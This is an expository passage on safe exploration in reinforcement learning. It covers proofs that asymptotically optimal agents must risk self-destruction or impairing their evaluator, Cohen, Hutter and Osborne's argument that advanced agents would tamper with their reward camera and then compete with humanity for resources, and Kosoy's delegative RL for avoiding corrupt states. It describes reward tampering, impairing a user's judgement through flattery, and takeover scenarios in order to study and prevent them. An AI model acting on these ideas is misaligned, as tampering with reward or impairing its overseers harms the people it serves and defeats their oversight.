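with probability 1, in every environment in the class. A *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent needs this difference to vanish only on average over time, so it can keep exploring at a decreasing rate.

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, not from the start. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives 0 reward from then on, whatever it does. This agent is asymptotically optimal because no policy could do better from that point.

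Cohen and colleagues showed that this seemingly modest requirement, which no past mistake can violate, is dangerous when the class contains every environment with computable probabilities, meaning probabilities that a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. Many of these environments have no fixed set of states, and some change their rules at an arbitrary time.

Their theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which they call the *No Heaven Assumption*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and value is scaled to the same range. The assumption rules out any course of action whose value approaches 1, so the agent can't secure near-maximal rewards forever, though it may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often.

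Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which some fixed, computable course of action would, with at least some fixed probability above zero, bring about the event within a set number of steps. Otherwise, it has become inaccessible. If the agent is only weakly asymptotically optimal, opportunities for an event that never happens may keep arising, but not in a lasting share of all time steps.

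Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event of the agent's destruction. They call the agent *incapacitated* if that event becomes inaccessible, because an advanced agent in the real world must have lost much of its ability to act if it can no longer reach any state in which it is destroyed. They compare this to a mental hospital, which restricts access to pens because a patient could use one to harm himself.

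### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent has tried a certain course of action 99 times in a recurring situation and never tries it again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the hundredth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. Since the agent never makes that attempt, its experience and behavior are the same in both environments. In the second environment, it could obtain a value of 1 with one more attempt, but its actual value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven Assumption. This difference never vanishes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the assumption. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore make the hundredth attempt and, by the same argument, keep trying the course of action forever.

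If each attempt has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. Michael Cohen has described such an agent as insatiably curious, because it would have to try killing everyone to check that this is not some kind of cheat code.

The argument also covers an agent that can impair its evaluator. If a sequence of messages would impair the evaluator, and the agent keeps getting chances to send it, the agent will eventually do so. If the impaired evaluator would give the maximum reward forever, the No Heaven Assumption would be false, because the theorem's rewards are observed rewards, and the theorem would not apply. But an asymptotically optimal agent that still had this option would eventually have to collect nearly as much observed reward as the option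 offers. It would therefore impair the evaluator to get that reward, unless it had found another way to get as much.

The theorem gives no indication of how long the agent will last, which could be longer than any real system runs. No computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so no real program fully meets the theorem's conditions. A program may be strongly asymptotically optimal in a smaller class of environments, but then the proof works only if that class still contains the imagined environments in which one more attempt leads to paradise.

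### Safe only in the long run

Cohen has also questioned whether an agent could be guaranteed safe even if exploration were not the problem. His post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* supposes an agent that correctly learns from evidence what people would want on reflection. Since such an agent can learn almost any set of values, some finite sequence of observations would convince it that every human was better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny but positive probability that they will write that sequence. The probability that the agent is safe for its whole lifetime is therefore less than 1. The argument does not hold in the long run, because the observed rate of flipped bits settles at its true, very low value, and a competent learner can allow for it.

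Cohen called cosmic rays a risk he was willing to take. He asked whether designers could aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit. One commenter objected to the title because the post shows only that nobody yet had a stronger result. The commenter suggested bounding the probability that the agent is still far from optimal at a given time, and thought this achievable in MDPs but probably not in general environments. Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning already offers more than safety in the limit.

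The cosmic-ray argument rules out only a guarantee that holds with probability 1, and a designer could accept a one-in-a-trillion risk. The swapped actions are a much greater obstacle because the probability of disaster is at least one half in one of the two worlds. In both cases, it matters whether a guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime or only its behavior in the limit. An agent that impairs its user in the first week and behaves perfectly afterward can be asymptotically safe, but a regret bound also includes the losses from that first week.

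### What a designer has to give up

One solution is to give up the guarantee of optimal behaviour in every environment. An agent that maximises expected reward under a prior may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to action 1 always giving 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that action 1 will always give 0 rises to 102/103, or about 99 percent. Another attempt would then have an expected value of at most about 0.46, so the agent keeps taking action 0 and never finds out if action 1 starts giving a reward of 1 at step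 150.

Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when exploration is dangerous. The drawback is that the agent's behavior then depends on its prior. Leike and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently bad prior can make a Bayesian agent follow any policy, however poor, that yields some reward. The designers could instead tell the agent in advance which actions are catastrophic, but to protect a human evaluator this way, they would have to specify everything that might impair her.

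Alternatively, the agent can give up its autonomy while it learns and ask a mentor who already knows what is dangerous. This still requires assumptions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs to get the overall probability. A 99.9 percent chance of safety per round leaves only a 37 percent chance over 1,000 rounds. They proved that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can become independent only if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

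In their later work, Plaut and colleagues also assumed that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, though less reliably when the states are less similar. They proved that the agent's average regret and its rate of asking both fall to zero, even when the agent is never reset and can make irreversible mistakes. Regret here is how much less the agent earns than the mentor would have from the same starting point, so entering a trap that the mentor would have avoided counts against the agent. But the mentor's own performance need not be optimal.

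Cohen and colleagues compared the two kinds of exploration on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Thompson sampling and two other agents designed for asymptotic optimality explored until they fell into traps. A fourth agent left exploration to a mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, this agent received more reward on average than the other three agents or the mentor, although it deferred to the mentor on only about 7 percent of its steps.

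The mentor in this test never made a mistake, and the agent could not alter the mentor's judgement. Even with such a mentor, Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that exploration is safe. The agent may still enter a destructive state when it is not exploring, because it wrongly believes that going there is best.

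## Could there be a good reason to enter one?

In June 2019, Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed whether an agent should ever explore a corrupt state. Shah had written about Kosoy's work on delegation and doubted that it dealt with agents that exploit faults in their own reward. He wrote that if the advisor never goes near such a fault, the agent will not either, but a guarantee that keeps the agent away from every place where a fault could occur did not feel to him like much progress. Kosoy replied that a modified version of the algorithm works by keeping the agent out of such places, and that she was not sure why he thought this a bad approach. She asked whether an agent should explore a corrupt state in which the human's brain "has been somehow scrambled" so that they give high rewards, and Shah agreed that it should not.

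Neither of them spelled out why, perhaps because the answer seems obvious. The following reconstruction is in neither Kosoy's words nor Shah's:

1. The rewards an agent receives in a corrupt state say nothing reliable about the true reward there.
2. Entering the state does harm, and the harm may be permanent.
3. The agent or its designers can learn whatever is worth knowing about the state in some other way.

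If all of this holds, the agent should not enter the state to learn about it. It clearly holds for the scrambled brain. But Kosoy stipulates that the brain is scrambled, and an agent that knew this would have little left to learn. In practice, an agent would only suspect that a state was corrupt, and some corrupt states do far less damage than the one in Kosoy's example.

### What a visit can teach

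Suppose the email assistant could adopt a new, very intimate style of writing to its user. There is a probability of 0.1 that the style is simply good for her, in which case each reply has a true reward of 1. Otherwise the style will impair her judgement, and each reply has a true reward of 0. She will give five stars either way, so the observed reward is always 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the style is good after the assistant has tried it and observed a 1 is

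(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

The assistant has learned nothing.

A psychologist's verdict on the messages can provide a check that does not depend on her ratings. Suppose the verdict is right 90 percent of the time, whether the style is good or bad. The probability that the style is good and the verdict favourable is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that the style is bad and the verdict favourable is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A favourable verdict therefore raises the probability that the style is good from 0.1 to 0.5, and an unfavourable one lowers it to about 0.012.

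The value of this depends on when the psychologist can give the verdict and what the assistant can still do afterwards. Suppose the assistant has 100 replies left, its ordinary replies have a true reward of 0.3 each, and future rewards are not discounted. If the check itself doesn't reduce the reward, the assistant can expect the following totals.

| What the assistant does | Expected true reward |
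|---|---|
| Keeps to its ordinary style | 30 |
| Adopts the new style without a check | 10 |
| Gets a verdict on drafts before sending any, and adopts the style if the verdict is favourable | 33.6 |
| Sends one reply in the new style, then gets the verdict, where any harm is reversible | 33.4 |
| Sends one reply in the new style, then gets the verdict, where any harm is permanent | 10 at most |

The 33.6 averages the 18 percent of cases with a favourable verdict, in which the assistant expects 50, and the other 82 percent, in which it carries on as before and gets 30. Sending a reply first lowers this figure a little, because that reply will probably be bad. If the harm is permanent, the verdict is worthless, because even when the assistant correctly returns to its ordinary style after an unfavourable verdict, the user is already impaired and the ordinary replies no longer earn anything.

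A visit therefore helps only if the agent cannot make the check from outside and will almost certainly be able to undo the visit. With these numbers, sending the trial reply beats using the ordinary style only if a bad style has less than about a 14 percent chance of doing permanent harm.

Who carries out the check also matters. If the assistant asks its user whether she feels well, and an impaired user always says yes, then a yes slightly lowers the probability that the style is good, to about 0.09.

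Rewards in a corrupt state can still be informative if the assistant already knows how an impaired user would behave. Suppose a healthy user who loves the style gives fewer than five stars one time in ten, while an impaired user always gives five. Ten perfect ratings in a row then lower the probability that the style is good from 0.1 to about 0.04, and a single four-star rating proves that the user is well. If impairment could also make her ratings erratic, a four-star rating would no longer prove this.

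### Where the argument is weaker

The robot in the shower is a much better candidate for exploration than the scrambled brain. Its sensor dries out, nobody gets hurt, and an engineer can see that the robot is doing nothing useful while its reward reads 1. One supervised visit could reveal a fault the designers had never thought of. The designers would have to keep the false rewards out of training, or the robot would learn to go back. They might also be able to splash the sensor on a workbench instead of sending the robot into the shower.

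A second reason to enter a corrupt state is to find out where corruption begins. Kosoy suggested to Shah that he might be objecting that her model treats corruption as all or nothing, when in the real world it is continuous. The email assistant's user benefits from some encouragement but not from a great deal of flattery, and an assistant that knows only the extremes will have to avoid much that is useful. Suppose there are sixteen levels of flattery, and only the lowest is known to be harmless. If the assistant halves the remaining range with each trial, it finds the edge in four trials, but all four may be harmful. If it goes up one level at a time, it may need fifteen trials, but at most one is harmful. Both methods need a reliable check at every level. The designers could also settle for a safety margin, since stopping two levels short of the edge gives up only the extra value of those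 two levels.

Avoiding suspect states can also lose reward, because some of them are good. If the assistant persuaded its sleepless user to see a doctor, she might well rate everything more generously afterwards, and with good reason. In the earlier example, the assistant that keeps to its ordinary style forgoes 70 units of reward if the new style was harmless. That happens one time in ten, so the average loss is 7. Adopting the style unchecked loses 30 units nine times in ten, an average of 27. Staying out is right on those odds, but an agent that suspected everything unfamiliar would incur the smaller loss again and again.

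One can easily choose a measure that hides this loss. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy notes that replacing a reward the agent cannot observe with its expected value, given the agent's beliefs, leaves expected utility unchanged. Scoring the new style at 0.1 per reply is such a replacement. But the replacement changes regret. If the style is in fact good, an agent that knew this would collect 100, and the cautious assistant's regret is 70. After the replacement, the ideal agent in the comparison must also score the style at 0.1, so it too would keep to the ordinary style, and the assistant's regret would appear to be zero.

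The case against exploring corrupt states does not justify a rule against ever entering them, because in an emergency an agent may have good reason to enter one other than to learn. Suppose the user collapses and the assistant can call an ambulance. The paramedics will give her morphine, and for some hours any rating she taps will be meaningless. That state will be corrupt, but it will also be much the best one available. An agent that scores every corrupt state at zero forever, as the algorithm Kosoy was defending does, would count calling the ambulance as a disaster.

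### Harm to the person

In the table above, permanently damaging someone's mind counts as no greater a loss than a hundred worthless emails. A larger penalty could correct this, but many people would say that their objection to damaging someone's mind doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

Suppose a drug disables a person's judgement for one afternoon and then wears off completely, and a scan can show exactly what it did. Because the harm is reversible and the scan is reliable, a trial may well be worthwhile for the information it provides. It would still be wrong for an agent to secretly give its user the drug. If she volunteered, as people do for medical trials, most of the moral objection would disappear, but the ratings she gave that afternoon would still be useless.

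The moral objection is therefore independent of the calculation, and better tests do not weaken it. Whether benefits can outweigh it depends on one's ethics. Someone who judges actions only by their results will accept that enough benefit to other people could justify the damage, but those who believe people have a right not to have their minds altered without consent will accept this only in extreme cases, if at all. The assistant's 10 percent chance that the style is harmless would do little to reassure them, because trying it imposes a 90 percent risk of serious injury on somebody who has not agreed to it.

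The objection also applies to causing the state, which differs from being in it. Kosoy's phrase does not specify who or what scrambled the brain. If the user has a stroke, the assistant has wronged no one by being present, and it should get help.

### The agent's own reason to experiment

All these reasons for and against a visit concern true reward. An agent that cares only about its observed reward has another reason to experiment, which Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne describe in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022).

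Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. The box removes the usual difficulty of measuring what people want, so a badly chosen reward function can't explain the outcome.

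After a while, two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. Its reward may be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the *distal* and the *proximal* model, because the box is further from the agent's computation than the camera. The two numbers have always been the same, but the agent can make them differ by putting a piece of paper with another number between the box and the camera. If it does, its reward will match the paper. That refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent will try to maximise what the camera sees.

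Holding up the paper puts the agent in a corrupt state, because the box still shows the true reward and the camera does not. The agent can't learn how good the world is from the reward it receives there, but it can learn exactly where its reward comes from, which is extremely valuable for this agent.

By a rough calculation, even a slight suspicion can justify the test. Suppose the agent keeps the box at 0.4 by working, has 10,000 steps left, and would miss one step of work to run the test. If the reward depends on the box, the agent loses at most 0.4 by testing. If the reward depends on the camera, a paper with a 1 on it gains the agent 0.6 on that step and, provided nobody interferes, on every later one. The test is then worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above about 1 in 15,000. With only five steps left, that threshold rises to about 12 percent.

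Cohen and Hutter then argue that such an agent would be incompatible with human survival. The agent would never stop trying to make it more certain that the camera sees a 1 forever, because some threat to the camera always remains, such as an asteroid or a person who wants to take the paper away. More energy can always reduce these threats a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy there is.

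### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only to very advanced agents that plan over the long term, and it rests on several assumptions about them, which Cohen discussed in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent must be at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes running a test when the benefit of knowing the answer outweighs the test's downsides. Cohen does not think this kind of planning is inevitable, and he has designed a theoretical agent that lacks it. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce it unless somebody deliberately prevents it.

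Next, the agent must not start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. A chess program probably has this bias, because "I am rewarded for winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates a chess game and rewards me when it registers a win". Even a very strong program would have no reason to test the second hypothesis, and it would struggle to find a test because it can only move pieces. Cohen thinks an agent that does varied work in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity, and the agent has many easy tests to choose from.

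The step from a piece of paper to catastrophe requires two more assumptions, that the agent can gain enough power to secure its reward and that an advanced agent can beat people in a contest for that power. Cohen points out that anything less than a complete takeover would be a poor plan, because people would notice the tampering and switch the agent off.

One of the interviewers asked whether designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that they would need a signal, such as a button, to tell it this, and that the agent could then hypothesize that its reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is a little more complicated than the old proximal model, and he acknowledged that enough such tricks might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to give it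 much weight. He would like other researchers to investigate whether they do.

The most fundamental objection is that reinforcement learning agents do not, in general, aim at reward, as Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reward determines which behaviour a system keeps during training, and that behaviour need not be a search for reward. One of the interviewers compared training to breeding from the dog in each litter that is best at a trick. The dogs get better at the trick, although none of them receives a treat.

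Cohen answered that some tasks cannot be done well this way. For example, an agent might have to play a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must work out in the first few rounds of each game what earns points, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. The agent can interfere with any such observation. Cohen also thinks part of the disagreement is verbal. If one person says that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, and another says that it just wants to win, he takes them to mean the same thing.

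The interviewers also pointed out that evolution selected humans for having descendants, yet most people do not make that their aim. Cohen replied that evolution is slow, acts only on lives people have actually lived, and has had no time to adapt anyone to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can train on situations that have never occurred, so it can correct such gaps much faster.

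Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay is about *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and do not learn a model of the environment. This narrows the dispute, because Cohen, Hutter and Osborne have in mind agents that do model their environment and plan. However, *When is reward ever the optimization target* presents a counter-argument, credited to the writer gwern, that model-free training can produce a system that has learned to model its surroundings and plan for reward. Evolution, for example, has no model of anything, yet it produced people who can plan many moves ahead in Go. Turner's objection is a good reason not to assume that every trained system will reach for the paper, but it does not show that none will.

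Zac Kenton and his colleagues had reviewed the argument as one of several accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Replying to Cohen, Kenton raised three points. He said it was hard to tell which of the paper's assumptions would hold, because the paper gives little detail about how advanced agents will be built. He added that the agent might generalise wrongly from its training, pursue some unrelated goal and so have no interest in the camera. He also wanted an explanation of why the agent would need all available energy to protect its computer, when it could stop once the reward was secure enough.

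Cohen considered it a strength that the argument does not depend on a particular kind of model. On the second point, he said that an agent certain of one account of its goal would perform poorly in many unfamiliar situations, so very advanced agents will probably continue to consider several. He answered the third by asking whether extra resources do not always make the reward at least slightly safer. They may well do so, but this matters only to an agent that would do anything to raise its chance of a perfect score from 99.9999 to 99.99999 percent, and a designer could try to build one that would not. The case that an advanced agent would run the test is therefore considerably stronger than the case that it would then use up all the energy on Earth.

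Even so, letting an agent test a harmless fault carries a risk. Drying the sensor restores the robot but does not erase what the robot learned in the shower. A simple robot learns at most that showers are rewarding, which its designers can train away. An agent that reasons about the source of its reward might conclude that the sensor is what matters, and apply that conclusion to all its sensors. Designers studying a fault would do better to test the sensor without the agent, or at least to keep the result from an agent that could use it.

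### Accident or intent

Shah had a broader doubt about research on traps. He thought an AI system was extremely unlikely to do something catastrophic and irreversible by accident, and he worried much more about a system that works against people and causes the catastrophe on purpose. If he is right, a theory of how to explore without falling into traps addresses the lesser danger.

Kosoy answered that most "intentional" catastrophes are, from a suitable point of view, due to ignorance. One can describe an agent that hacks its own reward channel as intentionally acting against its designers, or equally as not knowing the true model of corruption, meaning which states falsify the reward and how. Her other example was a *malign hypothesis*. One of the hypotheses an agent considers might itself describe a scheming agent, which predicts correctly until the first agent trusts it and then makes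 a false prediction that leads to disaster. The scheming agent acts intentionally, but the agent that relies on its predictions is only mistaken. Kosoy allowed for exceptions, chiefly hostile processes that break through the boundary the theory draws between an agent and its environment.

Shah said this made sense to him at a high level, but that he had trouble connecting it to the mathematics. As he understood delegative reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one given reward function and cannot learn that it should maximise another.

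Whether ignorance explains an agent's choice depends on what the agent maximises. Suppose two assistants both know there is a 10 percent chance that the intimate style is good. One maximises observed reward, so it adopts the intimate style, which earns 1 per reply, over its ordinary style, which earns 0.3. The other maximises expected true reward, so it compares 0.1 with 0.3 and keeps the ordinary style. If both then learn that the intimate style will impair the user, the second assistant lowers its estimate from 0.1 to 0, and would stop if it had been about to adopt the style. The first still expects 1 per reply and carries on, because it already knew everything that mattered to its choice.

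The agent with the piece of paper is like the first assistant. By the end of its experiment it knows that the box and the camera disagree, and it chooses the camera. It may still not know what its designers meant by reward, but telling it would change nothing, since it does not use that information to choose its actions. Shah's worry is justified for such agents, and more knowledge of corruption would only make them better at exploiting it.

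Kosoy's reply holds for agents built to treat observed reward as evidence about true reward. The modified algorithm she was defending is meant for such agents, as she explained when Shah asked whether corrupt states required a different method. Kosoy has them learn about corruption by watching the advisor, and assumes that the advisor's actions never lead from an uncorrupted state into a corrupt one.

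## How can an agent stay out of states it has never visited?

An agent can learn about a state without anyone entering it, by watching what its advisor avoids. Suppose the house robot brings its evaluator a tablet each morning from either a white bottle or a blue one. One holds her usual medicine, and the other holds a drug that would permanently wreck her judgement, after which she would give the robot the maximum reward whatever it did. Only she knows which is which. If the robot lets her choose and she picks the white bottle, it learns that the blue one is probably dangerous without her having to take the drug. Her choice is a kind of decoupled feedback, because the robot gets evidence about the corrupt state while her judgement is still sound.

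Delegative reinforcement learning (DRL) turns this idea into an algorithm with a regret bound. Kosoy points out that people already know how to avoid traps in any task a person can do, but much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down. An agent that can hand a decision over to a person can still use that knowledge.

### The algorithm

In each round, the agent either acts itself or delegates to the advisor. When it delegates, the advisor picks the action, which affects the environment exactly as if the agent had taken it. The agent observes the advisor's action and the state that follows.

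The agent starts with a finite list of *N* equally probable hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how actions change the state and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. For example, one of the robot's hypotheses might be that the blue bottle is harmful and that the advisor always takes the white one. The agent knows in advance what reward each state gives, so it is uncertain only about the effects of actions and the advisor's behavior.

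The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and keep it for *T* rounds.
2. In each round, find the action that is best in the long run if the drawn hypothesis is true.
3. Check that action against every hypothesis still on the list. If each of them gives the advisor some chance of taking it in the present state, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
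4. Update the probability of every hypothesis by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
5. Discard any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η, and rescale the others so that they add up to 1.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through the *T* rounds, it takes any action that passes the check in the remaining rounds, and delegates when none does. The check takes none of the advisor's time, because the agent consults only its own hypotheses about her.

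The check protects the agent only if the advisor is reliable. Kosoy calls an advisor *ε-sane* if, in every state, she avoids actions that lead into a trap and has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. She must be ε-sane under every hypothesis on the list. As long as the list still contains the true hypothesis, she might really take any action that passes the check, so that action doesn't lead into a trap, even if neither she nor the agent has ever tried it.

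The agent can outdo the advisor because she is required to act optimally some of the time. Even if ε is only 0.01, she must occasionally take the best action, so the agent can find it while choosing only from actions she might take. Without this requirement, she might never take an action that is harmless and excellent, and the agent could not discover it by watching her. A sane advisor can also be nearly useless. If no action is dangerous, an advisor who chooses at random is ε-sane as long as ε is less than one divided by the number of actions. An agent that always delegated to her would lose a fixed share of the achievable reward forever.

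Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take small risks. Otherwise a single hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could force it to keep delegating. But a run of misleading observations may cause the agent to discard the true hypothesis, and the check then guarantees nothing. The probability of discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(*N* − 1), which is 0.9 percent with ten hypotheses (*N* = 10) and a threshold of η = 0.001.

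### How much the agent loses

The agent delegates when it has real doubt about whether the advisor would ever take an action, so her choice is always informative. With *N* equally probable hypotheses, the agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln *N*. Kosoy proves that each delegation reduces this entropy, on average, by an amount at least proportional to ηε, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln *N*/(ηε) as long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out.

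The regret bound uses the scale on which a loss of 1 means losing everything. Averaged over the hypotheses, the regret is at most

C · [ ηN + *t*/T + √((1 − γ) T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ) T ln N / η²)(1/ε + A) ]

Here *A* is the number of actions, *t* measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be, and *C* is a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified. ηN covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, and *t*/T covers the after-effects of changing plans every T rounds. The square root is the loss from following wrong hypotheses until the results show they are wrong, and the last term is the loss from delegating.

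A smaller η makes the agent less likely to discard the truth, but also makes it delegate more. A larger T means fewer changes of plan but more time spent on each wrong plan. Kosoy balances these effects by making η proportional to *x* and T proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* = (1 − γ)^(1/4). The square root then contains *x*⁴ · (1/*x*) · (1/*x*), which is *x*², and the last term contains *x*⁴ · (1/*x*) · (1/*x*²), which is *x*. All four terms shrink in proportion to *x*, so the normalised regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

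An agent with discount factor γ plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. The bounds give the following figures, ignoring constants and the number of hypotheses.

| 1 − γ | Rounds planned ahead | Share of value lost | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10^−8 | 100 million | 0.01 | 100 |

Planning 10,000 times further ahead cuts the share of reward lost by a factor of ten. The total loss still grows, from about 1,000 rounds' worth of reward to about a million, but more slowly than the number of rounds.

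These figures flatter the algorithm. For any one hypothesis, the full bound is

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (*t* + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

so it grows slightly faster than N^1.5. With ten hypotheses, N^1.5 is about 32, which raises the 0.1 in the table to 3.2. Since nobody can lose more than everything, a bound above 1 gives no information. The 0.01 becomes 0.32, which does. With 100 hypotheses, N^1.5 is 1,000, and the bound is informative only if the agent plans more than a trillion rounds ahead, even if every other factor is 1. The algorithm may do much better than its bound in practice, but Kosoy proves nothing to that effect.

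The bound on the probability that the agent delegates more than *K* times has the same weakness. It has two parts, one of which is proportional to 1/*K* and grows with N^1.5. The other doesn't depend on *K*, because it covers the case where the agent loses the true hypothesis, after which it might delegate any number of times.

The designers must also choose γ in advance, because η and T depend on it. An agent tuned to plan 10,000 rounds ahead has no guarantee of doing well over 100 million rounds.

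### Corrupt states as traps

The algorithm described so far assumes that the reward is reliable everywhere. Two years before the paper, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) had allowed for corrupt states, in which neither the reward nor the advisor is reliable. Kosoy's solution changes the hypotheses but not the algorithm.

Each hypothesis specifies which states are corrupt. Kosoy replaces all of these with a single new state, which gives a reward of zero and which no action can leave. If an action would have led to one corrupt state with probability 0.2 and to another with probability 0.1, it now leads to the new state with probability 0.3. Everything that happens among uncorrupted states stays the same. Because corrupt states are now treated as a trap, the agent can avoid them in the same way it already avoids other traps.

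For this to work, the advisor must be *locally ε-sane*, which means that she has to behave well only while the agent is in an uncorrupted state. The agent must start in such a state, and in every uncorrupted state four conditions must hold:

- No action that the advisor might take leads to a corrupt state.
- No action that she might take permanently lowers the value the agent can still achieve.
- With a probability greater than ε, she takes an action that is also nearly optimal in its lesser consequences.
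- Some action is certain to keep the agent among uncorrupted states and is as good as the best action available, except for very small differences.

Kosoy defines "nearly optimal" and "very small" exactly by writing the value of an action as a series in powers of 1 − γ. A permanent loss appears in the first term, and a one-off loss, such as a single bad reply, appears in the second. The advisor must avoid every permanent loss and have some chance of also avoiding one-off losses. The action that stays among uncorrupted states must match the best action in the first three terms.

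Any two hypotheses must also assign the same reward to every state that is uncorrupted under both. They can assign different rewards to a state that is corrupt under either one.

Under these conditions, Kosoy proves as Corollary 2 that a single policy has a regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), whichever hypothesis on the finite list is true. Kosoy first shows that a locally sane advisor is sane in the altered environment, where the states in which she might misbehave no longer exist, so the earlier bound applies there. Restoring the corrupt states cannot lower the agent's reward, since the replacement state gives the lowest possible reward forever. Removing them does not noticeably lower the best achievable value either, because there is always an action that avoids corruption and is almost as good as any other. The bound therefore holds in the original environment too. If the list of hypotheses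 is infinite but countable, Kosoy shows that the regret still approaches zero, but does not give a rate.

The fourth condition rules out emergencies such as the user's collapse, where every good course of action leads through a corrupt state. Kosoy calls the requirements on the advisor unrealistic for humans. Kosoy also says they make the theory unsuitable for AI meant to prevent catastrophes, because the advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe herself.

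They are still much weaker than the requirement in her previous version of the setting, in which only the advisor could see the reward. That version required the advisor's most likely action to be the optimal one, but its total loss over *n* rounds was smaller, of order *n*^(2/3) instead of *n*^(3/4). Over 100 million rounds, that is about 215,000 instead of a million, again ignoring constants.

In a comment on the post, Michael Cohen wrote that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments. The proof discards every state that the agent cannot reach from its starting point, and he noted that this might leave only one state. But the proof does not assume that the agent can always get back, which ergodicity also requires. In Kosoy's two-action example, the agent can reach the trap from the start but can never leave it, so the proof does not discard the trap.

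### Two bottles

The robot's problem with the tablets is the simplest case of this kind. Suppose the true and observed rewards are both 0.8 on a day when the evaluator takes her medicine. If she takes the drug instead, she gives the robot an observed reward of 1 every day from then on. The robot has two hypotheses, each with the corrupt state already replaced.

| | Blue is harmful | White is harmful |
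|---|---|---|
| Result of a white tablet | 0.8 that day | 0 forever |
| Result of a blue tablet | 0 forever | 0.8 that day |
| What the evaluator takes if the robot delegates | White | Blue |

On the first morning, each hypothesis has a probability of one half. Suppose the robot draws "blue is harmful", which means it should give her a white tablet. Under the other hypothesis, she would never take a white one, so the action fails the check and the robot delegates. It would also delegate if it drew "white is harmful", because a blue tablet fails the same check.

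She takes a white tablet. By Bayes' rule, the probability that blue is harmful is now

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

From the second morning, the robot gives her white tablets without asking. It has delegated once and lost nothing, because the first day was also worth 0.8. A robot that learned by trying a bottle at random would have had a 50% chance of drugging her.

The robot now also knows how to obtain an observed reward of 1 every day, but it doesn't do so because its remaining hypothesis gives the corrupt state a reward of 0. The agent learns where the corrupt state is through delegation, but it stays away because of the replacement.

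One delegation was enough because her choice was certain under both hypotheses. Suppose there is a third hypothesis, in which both bottles are harmless and she picks one at random. Suppose that a day on a harmless blue tablet is worth 0.9, and that all three hypotheses start with a probability of 1/3. After she takes a white tablet on the first morning, the robot can rule out "white is harmful". "Blue is harmful" now has a probability of 2/3, and "both are harmless" has 1/3.

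Whenever the robot draws the hypothesis "both are harmless", it should give her a blue tablet. That action fails the check, so the robot delegates again. If blue really is harmful, she takes white every time, and each choice halves the odds that both are harmless. After seven delegations in all, the probability that both are harmless is 1/129, or about 0.8 percent. This is below the η of 0.01, so the robot discards the hypothesis and stops delegating.

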